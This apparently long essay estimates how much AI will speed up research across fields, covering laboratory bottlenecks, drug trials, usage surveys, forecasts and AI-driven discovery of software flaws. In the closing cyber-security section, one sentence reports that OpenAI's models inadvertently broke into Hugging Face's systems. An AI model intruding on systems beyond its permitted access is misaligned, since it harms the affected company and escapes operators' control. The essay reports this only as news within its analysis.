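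Many of the 12 also thought that they would lose more from a mistake than AI could save them. A neuroscientist described spending six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the devices that record their brain activity. The surgery to implant a device usually takes eight hours, and one operation took about sixteen. If bad advice from an AI system killed a rat during surgery, the months of training would be lost, so even a small risk of that isn't worth taking to save 20 minutes of reading.

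Other obstacles were practical. Some clean rooms ban phones and laptops, and wireless signals can interfere with brain recordings. Better equipment could solve these problems. AI was already useful when people had to work outside their expertise. A primate researcher building test equipment in the field asked ChatGPT which blade to use on acrylic glass. Many people have written about cutting acrylic, so the model could supply know-how the researcher lacked.

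Hou and colleagues recorded what 12 scientists think of AI but did not test how well it performs in laboratory work. Most of the scientists were early in their careers, and they mainly had chatbots in mind. Still, their accounts suggest that a shortage of people with practical skills will limit some fields even when ideas are plentiful. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the experiment. Ginkgo's robots, for example, did not have to keep cells alive because their method used no living cells, but studies of rat behaviour still need live animals.

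### What today's kind of AI could achieve

TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks what would happen if AI models kept their present mix of strengths but became faster, more knowledgeable and more reliable. Some tasks in biology might then go 10 or 100 times faster, but TsviBT thinks the design of novel experiments and conceptual understanding would speed up only a little. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits that division. Searching the literature, analysing data and predicting the shapes of ordinary proteins are in the fast group. The LabBench results suggest that deciding what to try next is still in the slow group.

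To see how much these differences matter, suppose a chemistry project and a cell biology project each need four rounds of experiment, and each round takes two weeks of thinking and six weeks in the laboratory. In the cell biology project, four of the six laboratory weeks are spent waiting for cells to grow. In the table, each improvement is added to the ones above it, and all the figures are illustrative.

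| Improvement | Chemistry project | Cell biology project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Thinking takes almost no time | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Better choices reduce four rounds to three | 18 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Robots do everything except growing cells 10 times faster | 1.8 weeks | 12.6 weeks |

Once the robots arrive, the chemistry project is about 18 times as fast and the cell biology project about 2.5 times as fast. Until then, both are only 1.8 times as fast. So chemistry's lead depends on machines that few laboratories have and that take years to build. The US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo to build a 97-robot laboratory in Washington State, due to open by 2030.

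## How much do trials and regulation hold back medicine?

A molecule that works in cells and mice is still years away from patients. The company that owns it has to complete safety tests, three phases of trials in people and a regulator's review, and most candidates fail on the way. In the table below, the discovery time is the industry average that Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, gives in *AI Meets IPF*. The other durations come from Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the companion to a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Daphne Koller. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

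| Stage | What happens | Typical length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target in the body and design a molecule to act on it | 30–48 months | – |
| Preclinical | Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 12 months | – |
| Phase 1 | First tests in people, mainly for safety | 18 months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | First real test of whether the drug works in patients | 30 months | 28% |
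| Phase 3 | Larger trial to confirm that it works | 30 months | 55% |
| Review and launch | The regulator examines the evidence | 18 months | 92% |

Multiplying the success rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 drugs enter trials for each one that reaches the market. The durations come from a 2010 model, but they are not too pessimistic. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade.

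### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

If AI made discovery instant, a successful drug would take 9 years instead of 11.5 to 13, a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4 times. That is the most AI can achieve for a single drug without changing the trials.

The comparison should also account for failures, because each one sends researchers back to the start. A team that works on only one drug at a time and spends 39 months on each discovery would need about 110 years on average to get one drug approved, at the rates in the table. Instant discovery would cut that to 62 years. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate to 56%, with discovery as slow as before, would help slightly more, cutting it to 59 years.

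Real companies test many drugs at once, which increases the advantage of a higher success rate over faster discovery. If the number of trials stays the same, instant discovery would bring each drug forward by a few years but would not increase the number approved each year. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would double that number, if someone pays for the extra Phase 3 trials. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz describes a model that compares equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success. Success in trials, especially around Phase 2, mattered most. Much AI work nevertheless goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data for it.

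Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 drugs in late-stage trials, which found that 57% of the failures were due to lack of efficacy and 17% to safety problems. Drugs seldom fail because they don't bind to their targets. Often the molecule does what its designers intended but the disease continues, because they were wrong about its cause. Stricter choices of target, dose and patients can help a great deal. After AstraZeneca adopted them, the share of its candidates that completed Phase 3 successfully rose from 4% to 19%. But that is only one company's record. According to *Six decades of evidence*, the failure rate for drugs in clinical trials across the industry has stayed between 80% and 91% since the 1960s, despite improvements in laboratory tools.

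Early evidence suggests that AI helps. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable drugs, and that they then did about as well as the others in Phase 2. If AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2. Raising Phase 1 success from 47% to 75% across the industry would produce about 1.6 times as many approved drugs. But the sample is small, and industry-wide success rates have not changed.

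### Where the time went for rentosertib

Insilico's drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years. AI picked out the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The dates below come from the company's accounts and the schedule in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

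| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | AI identifies the target |
| Mid-2021 | Insilico chooses the molecule to develop |
| June 2023 | Phase 2a begins to enrol patients |
| August 2024 | The last patient completes Phase 2a |
| September 2026 | The first patient takes the drug in Phase 3 |
| November 2028 (planned) | The last patient joins Phase 3 |
| December 2029 (planned) | First results |
| September 2030 (planned) | Approval |

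Choosing the molecule took about 18 months, 12 to 30 months less than the industry average. Over the whole path of almost 11 years, that is a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2 times. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "After that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

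Much of the delay is organisational. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that two years passed between the last Phase 2a patient and the first Phase 3 patient, even though Insilico skipped the usual Phase 2b trial. The average interval between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). In Insilico's Phase 3 trial, each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but finding all 320 patients will take 26 months. Recruiting at more hospitals could shorten the search, if the company paid for them and they had suitable patients.

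The drug may also fail. In Phase 2a, 71 patients in China took a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and doctors measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can forcibly exhale after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF* reports an average gain of 98.4 ml among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and an average loss of 20.3 ml among the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest gain that matters to patients at about 80 ml, so the improvement would matter if the drug caused it. However, a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference between the groups of 119 ml, with a range from just below zero to about 250, so chance could explain the difference. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether a benefit lasts. Better AI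 could not have settled either question without more patients and more time.

### Can AI compress a century of medicine into a decade?

Amodei predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He starts counting once millions of tireless, genius-level AIs exist. By the end of that period, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

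He starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new methods of measuring living things or intervening in them, such as gene editing. He expects the rate of these discoveries to rise tenfold, partly because most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. But he is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in one year, because experiments involve steps that take time and must happen in order.

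Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to separate its effect from chance, whereas a drug that works very well needs a smaller one. He also expects AI to develop cell models, animal models and simulations that predict human responses better, so that fewer drugs need another attempt.

A drug with twice the effect needs a trial with a quarter of the patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. If rentosertib's Phase 3 trial needed 80 patients instead of 320, enrolment at the planned rate would take six or seven months instead of 26, and the results would arrive after about 20 months instead of 39. The 52 weeks of treatment, which a smaller trial doesn't shorten, would take up more than half of those 20 months. A smaller trial would also miss more side effects. If 40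 of the 80 patients took the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 100 would have a two-in-three chance of not appearing.

Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a drug can be likely to succeed and still need a slow trial. Amodei had said in an interview that trials might take one year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo's counterexample is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. It has an unusually good animal model, and 83.7% of its Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Even if a drug prevented every fracture, researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in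 late-stage development.

Teslo also doubts that AI can learn to design drugs that are almost certain to work from today's data, which come mostly from cells and animals. The missing data have to come from trials in people. Amodei's better models could reduce this dependence on trials, but researchers would first have to check the models' predictions against human results.

The forecast depends heavily on how many attempts fit into the decade. Amodei assumes about a year per drug and "a few tries". At today's nine years from candidate to launch, only one attempt would fit. Running more trials side by side would help, but they would compete for patients, and recruitment is already hard. Deep Phenotype cites a study of 114 British trials that recruited between 1994 and 2002, of which only 31% reached their original recruitment target. Amodei's forecast is therefore much more plausible for biological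 knowledge, and for treatments with large, quick effects, than for medicine as a whole. Slow diseases may even lose funding, since investors prefer drugs they can test quickly. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers, where regulators usually accept early signs of benefit, attracted more than twice as much private research money as solid tumours.

Forecasters expect large gains from AI, but far smaller ones than Amodei does. In June and July 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) predicted health outcomes under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers:

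| | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert does not expect anything near a lifespan of 150 by the end of the century. The forecast difference of more than a million deaths a year reflects more than expectations about new drugs. Many of the forecasters thought these diseases persist because of poverty and weak health systems, and several expected AI to save lives mainly by making poor regions richer.

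### Delays from biology and delays from rules

Deep Phenotype divides the 108 months from candidate to launch by activity and estimates what AI could remove from each part.

| Part of the path | Months | What mainly sets its length | Months AI might save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and following patients | 54 | Biology | 0 |
| Running the trials: opening sites, finding patients, cleaning data | 26 | Organisation and money | 10.4–15.6 |
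| Regulatory review | 16 | Rules | 0 |
| Preclinical work | 12 | Biology and rules | 1.2–3 |

The savings total 11% to 17% of the time, a speed-up of at most 1.2 times. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and they probably overstate how much of the time biology takes. The 54 months include periods when some patients are already taking the drug while hospitals are still recruiting others. In rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, enrolment will take more than twice as long as any one patient's treatment. Better recruitment could therefore save more time than the table shows.

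Abolishing regulatory review would save 16 months, or 15%, about as much as AI. But regulators affect the timetable more through the evidence they require. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial measured lung function after 12 weeks, and Phase 3 will measure it after a year. Regulators partly decide how long a company has to follow patients, though they can't change how fast lungs scar. They can shorten the wait by accepting a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density, for instance, can stand in for fractures in osteoporosis trials, but getting it qualified took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure rather than the science. A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient, so each surrogate needs good evidence from earlier trials.

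Permission to start a trial is easier to speed up. In the United States, a Phase 1 trial usually needs review by both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Industry leaders told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast. This evidence is informal, but Insilico did run some of rentosertib's first human studies in Australia. Australia's system saves months at the start but doesn't shorten a long Phase 3 trial.

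The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example of fast development in an emergency. Amodei says the mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months, although in the United States this was at first an emergency authorisation. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It also helped that the vaccines had a large effect and that infections were common. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of more than 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. An osteoporosis trial with the same funding and regulatory help would still have had to wait for enough participants to have fractures.

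Amodei argues that the Covid vaccines should have taken about two months. But Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial began in late July 2020 and produced its results in November. Finishing in two months would have required regulators to authorise a vaccine before they knew whether it worked, or to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The delay clearly due to procedure was at most the few weeks between the trial results and the authorisation in December.

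## What order do measurements and forecasts point to?

So far, the argument that AI would speed up some fields more than others has been based on how research in each field works. Usage records and surveys provide a partly independent check, because they show where scientists already use AI and what still slows their research once they do.

In their September 2026 study, Codreanu and colleagues identified the scientific work in a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued specialised AI models for science, and surveyed working scientists. Most of the team were at Google, Google DeepMind or MIT. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the catalogue contained 2,690 models and that the survey covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

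Scientists use general models such as Gemini mostly for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Specialised models such as AlphaFold predict, classify and generate data within one domain. The two kinds overlap little, and the surveyed scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Chatbot records alone would therefore miss much of what AI does for science.

The main survey results, some of which come from Hall and from Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, are these:

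| What scientists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They use AI every day | Nearly half |
| Their main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| AI encourages safer projects in their own work | About half |
| Checking AI output takes more than a tenth of the time they save | 89% of those who save time |
| Checking takes more than a quarter of the time they save | 46% of those who save time |

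The average saving of nearly seven hours a week covers only the researchers who reported a net saving, as Campus Technology notes, so the average for everyone surveyed must be lower. Even seven hours is a modest gain. If a scientist can now do 40 hours of work in 33, the research goes at most 1.2 times as fast, and the gain is smaller if anything besides the scientist's own time limits it.

Fields differ in the expected direction. Nearly a quarter of respondents overall said that physical experiments or data collection held them up, compared with close to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. The gap between a quarter and a third is smaller than one would expect if laboratories matter as much as the earlier examples suggest. This may be because "physical sciences" covers theorists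 as well as experimenters.

With 637 respondents, the 44% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and recruitment through online panels could have shifted it further. The growing backlog is also hard to interpret because nobody assessed the quality of its hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering, but if most are weak, a field loses very little by leaving them untested.

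### Which fields use AI most

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) allows a finer comparison. Its lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and Benjamin Jones, the economist behind the model of bottlenecks. They analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 in Claude and Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Computer science has 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The subfield of AI and machine learning has 1.2% of researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the sessions, almost 13 times its share of researchers. Chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than expected for their numbers.

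Low use doesn't prove that AI is of little help. Computer scientists tend to adopt new software early, and Anthropic's filter for biological risk may have put some biologists off. The sample also covers only individual subscriptions, so it leaves out automated research systems that call the models directly.

Within each project, scientists use Claude least for some of the work they consider most important. Collecting data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for 11.5% of Claude sessions, while data analysis takes 27.6% of the time and accounts for 33.7% of sessions. The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey rated generating ideas and collecting data as most important for discovery. Liao and colleagues found a similar concentration of use in OpenAI's records, where reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

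Anthropic also had a language model judge how well AI could do each of 7,262 research tasks. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), scores rose with a task's suitability for reinforcement learning (correlation 0.78) and fell with the amount of hands-on work (−0.57). Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training that needs quick, reliable feedback, so these correlations support treating ease of verification as at least as important as physical work. But language models also helped write the task descriptions, so the correlations may partly reflect common beliefs about what AI is good at.

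### What the usage data imply for each field

Anthropic then estimated how much more research a fixed budget could produce with AI. In the table, the column for today gives the estimate if every scientist used current AI wherever it helps, and the last column gives the estimate if AI did all the work that isn't physical.

| Field | Today's AI, used everywhere | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
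| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |
| Art | 1.35 times | 15–16 times |

In an intermediate scenario, where AI does 75% of the non-physical work, computer science speeds up by a factor of about 8, economics by about 6, and laboratory sciences and medicine by 2 to 3.

The ceiling of 16 assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. AI would then do $95 worth of human work for $6, so if it did everything in a field, the same budget would buy about 16 times as much research. Halving the price of AI would double that ceiling.

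In chemistry, materials science, agriculture and biomedicine, about 40% of research hours go on physical work. Jones's approach shows why this matters so much. At θ = −1, when the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, each task slows progress in proportion to the square root of its cost. If 60% of the work becomes 16 times cheaper,

speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × √(1/16))² = 3.3

which falls within Anthropic's range. Free AI would raise this to 6.25. If the physical work consisted entirely of serial time, even instant AI would give a speed-up of only 2.5.

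Art goes from last place in one column to joint first in the other because the final scenario assumes that AI can do all the interpretation in the humanities. But it is hard to train AI on work whose quality people dispute, so the model is more useful for showing how much laboratories hold a field back than for ranking fields where good work is hard to recognise.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the multiples are modelled, not observed, and that the model does not fully account for equipment, materials or the quality of hypotheses. The multiples also apply only to research, while teaching, peer review and similar duties take an estimated 63% of researchers' time.

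### More papers on fewer questions

The evidence that AI narrows what scientists work on is fairly consistent, though much of it is old. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but not mathematics or computer science, so it can't show whether the fields that sped up first have narrowed too.

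*When AI Meets Science* (2026) covers a wider range of fields and also finds that AI-based papers span fewer topics than other papers. The AI-based papers attract more attention and more retractions. The retractions could mean the work is worse, but more widely read papers are also more likely to have their errors found. In 2024, AI-based papers generally made up less than 5% of a field's output, so these results describe early adopters using older tools.

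The Google survey is more recent, but its results are mixed. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, yet most also said it had made research agendas broader and more ambitious. Both could be true, since a biologist who uses AI to read about physics may get bolder ideas but still choose the project with a ready-made dataset because AI can finish it quickly.

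Narrowing the range of approaches that researchers try can make success less likely. Suppose that ten teams work on a disease and each approach has a 10% chance of success. If every team tries a different approach, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If AI leads all ten teams to the same approach, the chance is 10%, however many papers they publish.

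AI labour would widen existing gaps within a field. Work on protein structures, where data are plentiful, could speed up while research on how living cells change over time loses scientists and funding.

### Could AI slow science down?

Codreanu and colleagues cite concerns that AI-generated papers will overwhelm peer review, that scientists will think they understand more than they do, and that models trained on existing literature will steer people towards familiar ideas.

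More research could lead to less progress if reviewers cannot keep up. Suppose they can examine 100 papers a month, and 30 of the 100 they receive are valuable. AI then raises the number they receive to 300, of which 60 are valuable. If the reviewers cannot tell in advance which papers deserve attention, the 100 they examine will include about 20 valuable ones. That is a third fewer than before, even though scientists are producing twice as many.

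An easy way to discard bad papers would reverse that outcome. Mathematicians can use proof checkers to catch false results, though not dull ones. Biomedical researchers have nothing comparable because each of their tests is slow, costly and only partly informative, according to Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). A slowdown is therefore most plausible in the fields that already stand to gain least from AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

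Blekhman argues, more moderately, that the gains will come late. Computers did not produce clear productivity gains until the late 1990s, after a lag of more than a decade, and the gains required organisations to change how they worked. Blekhman expects science to follow the same pattern or a worse one, because its bottlenecks are physical, institutional and human. Getting a grant, for example, takes 12 to 18 months.

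This evidence gives good reason to expect smaller speed-ups than the output figures suggest, especially where checking is difficult, though it doesn't show that any field has slowed down. Blekhman's comparison fits biomedicine better than mathematics, where AI began to solve famous problems without universities having to reorganise first.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

Forecasts made before the 2026 results can now be compared with them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extrapolates the growth in computing power. It projects that training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computing power as training those of 2025, and that AI will keep improving at tasks where larger models already do better.

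On that basis, Epoch expected desk-based research to flourish. It thought software and mathematics were particularly likely to benefit because experiments hold them back less. It also expected physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research, and this order looks right so far.

The forecast for mathematics was far too slow. Epoch expected AI to help mathematicians formalise proof sketches by 2030. Its examples of tasks on which larger models had not yet done much better included proving a substantial new theorem without help. Little more than a year later, AI had done both and formalised proofs thousands of pages long.

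Epoch's method partly explains the mistake. It was meant to give a minimum, and it could extrapolate only where a trend already existed. Epoch also treated computing power as the main driver of progress, while warning that AI could improve faster if that assumption was wrong. Jared Kaplan says better algorithms contributed most to recent gains, which suggests the assumption was at least partly wrong.

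Epoch's forecast for medicine has held up better. Epoch thought AI was unlikely to contribute to any approved drug by 2030, because drugs approved by then would already have been in development in 2025. But rentosertib was already in development then, and Insilico plans for its approval in September 2030. At the industry's average success rates for Phase 3 and review, the drug has about a 50% chance of approval, before allowing for delays. Epoch could therefore be wrong by a few months about one drug, but its forecast of slow progress in medicine would still be largely right.

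LEAP, the expert panel whose health forecasts appeared earlier, made a similar mistake about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in AI, economics, industry and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Alpöge released the Riemann proof a year and ten days after the forecasts came out.

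One event cannot refute a forecast of 60%, but its timing can still be surprising. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would mean only about a 6% chance in the first year. The panel was also too cautious about FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the test's first three tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra has since scored above 90% on the harder fourth tier.

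LEAP's experts disagreed much more about medicine. The most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in more than half of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10%. The forecasts covered only drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022, which probably excludes rentosertib.

Drugs now take nine years to get from candidate to launch. At that pace, most drugs that reach the market in 2040 will have been chosen as candidates by about 2031. So the optimists could be right even if trials never get faster, as long as AI takes over most drug discovery within five years. That would greatly change how companies find drugs, but it wouldn't necessarily give patients many more useful ones.

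Both forecasts got the order of fields broadly right because it depends on things that change slowly, such as how long trials last and whether a computer can check an answer. The pace depends on how quickly AI improves, and both forecasts underestimated how quickly it would improve in mathematics. Medicine has seen no comparable advance so far, so the gap between the fastest and slowest fields is already wider than the forecasters expected.

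Today's predictions about timing deserve similar caution. About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expect AI to carry out entire research projects on its own by 2030, while Radar Digital reports that 16% think it never will.

### A ranking of fields

The table ranks seven groups of fields by how much AI labour is likely to speed them up over the next five years or so, measured by results that other people can check and use. The ranking is a judgement because nobody has measured all five properties in every field. Each entry gives the size of the obstacle.

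| Place | Fields | Physical experiments | Data | Regulation | Tacit skill | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science | None | Small | None | Small | Small |
| 2 | Software and AI research | Small, but AI research needs scarce chips | Small | Small | Small | Medium |
| 3 | Theoretical physics, statistics, economics and similar work on existing data | Small | Medium | Small | Small | Medium to large |
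| 4 | Chemistry and materials science | Medium | Medium | Small | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | Cell and animal biology | Large | Large | Medium | Large | Large |
| 6 | Clinical medicine | Large | Large | Large | Medium | Large |
| 7 | Large-instrument physics | Very large | Large | Small | Large | Large |

A single bottleneck can hold back a field that has no other difficulties, so adding up the obstacles would be misleading. Large-instrument physics is lightly regulated but comes last, because particle physicists share a few accelerators and a new one takes many years to plan and build. Doctors can at least run trials in many hospitals at once, and some treatments show their effects quickly.

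The order of the last two fields, clinical medicine and large-instrument physics, is one of the least certain parts of the ranking. Physicists and astronomers have large archives of measurements, and AI can reanalyse them without a new instrument. If AI found effects in old data that later observations confirmed, large-instrument physics would move above clinical medicine and perhaps above animal biology. Medicine would rank more clearly above physics if regulators accepted surrogate endpoints for several common diseases.

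Third and fourth place could also change. Economists have plenty of data, but it is often hard to tell whether one thing caused another, and faster analysis doesn't settle that. Anthropic's estimates for today's AI show a 1.36-fold gain for anthropology, slightly less than the 1.41-fold gain for chemistry, so fields that rely heavily on interpretation may belong below chemistry. Chemistry would also move up if ordinary university groups could affordably send most of their experiments to robots. Economics and statistics would have a stronger claim to third place if independent teams repeated a large sample of AI-produced studies and most of the results held up.

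AI research might overtake mathematics. METR's findings suggest that AI labour has already sped up progress at Anthropic substantially, and better models could speed it up further. Mathematics has more spectacular results, but mathematicians may take years to absorb them. Similar estimates from several AI companies would help settle the order, especially if they showed progress still accelerating while the supply of chips grew slowly. For mathematics, the most useful evidence would be how often people build new work on the AI proofs of 2026.

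## What does early progress in software and mathematics mean for cyber security?

AI labour will probably speed up computer hacking before other dangerous uses of science. Finding a flaw in a program requires no laboratory, materials or licence. Much of the world's code is public, and so are catalogues of past flaws. Anyone who thinks they have found a flaw can check almost instantly by attacking their own copy of the program.

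A complete attack on an organisation is harder to automate than the search for software flaws. The attacker usually has no copy of the organisation's network to practise on, and a failed attempt may alert its defenders. AI will therefore probably speed up the search for flaws more than it speeds up whole attacks.

### What AI systems have found

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, so they could look for flaws in their own software. After a month they had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older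 Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code that volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six independent security firms, then checked 1,752 of these serious reports. Of those, 90.6% described real flaws, but only 62.4% described flaws as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, the 6,202 reports would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate is too high if the reviewers began with the most convincing reports.

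Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on two "cyber ranges", which simulate attacks that take many steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. So AI can already link the steps of an attack, although a real network may have staff who notice and respond. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber security, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

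Some outsiders are unconvinced by Anthropic's figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also complains that the company withholds the details others would need to check its claims. If he is right that other models are just as good, that is not reassuring, because attackers already have access to them.

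The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. That means they accepted at most 44%, a much worse record than 90.6%. VulnCheck says the scanner behind such reports leaves the checking to maintainers, so the curl team probably saw false alarms that the security firms would have removed.

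There is less evidence from real attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The incident shows that AI models can break into a real company's systems even when nobody intends it, but it is weak evidence of what criminals can do with public models, which have safeguards against misuse.

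By November, VulnCheck had counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and knew of attackers using only two. Most may have been hard to exploit, or the software's owners may have fixed them in time. The count leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. By November, according to VulnCheck, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

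Those numbers exaggerate the problem. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. It may also miss some open-source fixes. Developers usually wait until a flaw is fixed before they publish it, and the public catalogue credits Anthropic with twice as many flaws as Anthropic's record marks as fixed.

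Fixing flaws goes much faster when a company owns the code. In three weeks, business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, largely because they were working on their own programs. Open-source projects have fewer people to do this work. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of these projects, paused its security work on 17 September for almost three weeks to let people rest. It still published a record 34 flaws that month. Paying people can help. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a project run by the software company Red Hat had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October.

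Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. A maintainer who needed two weeks for each flaw and worked on one at a time could fix six in 90 days. If an AI system reported 20 at once, 14 would still be open after 90 days, when researchers would be free to publish them. AI can often write a fix within minutes, but somebody has to check that it closes the flaw without breaking other programs that depend on the code.

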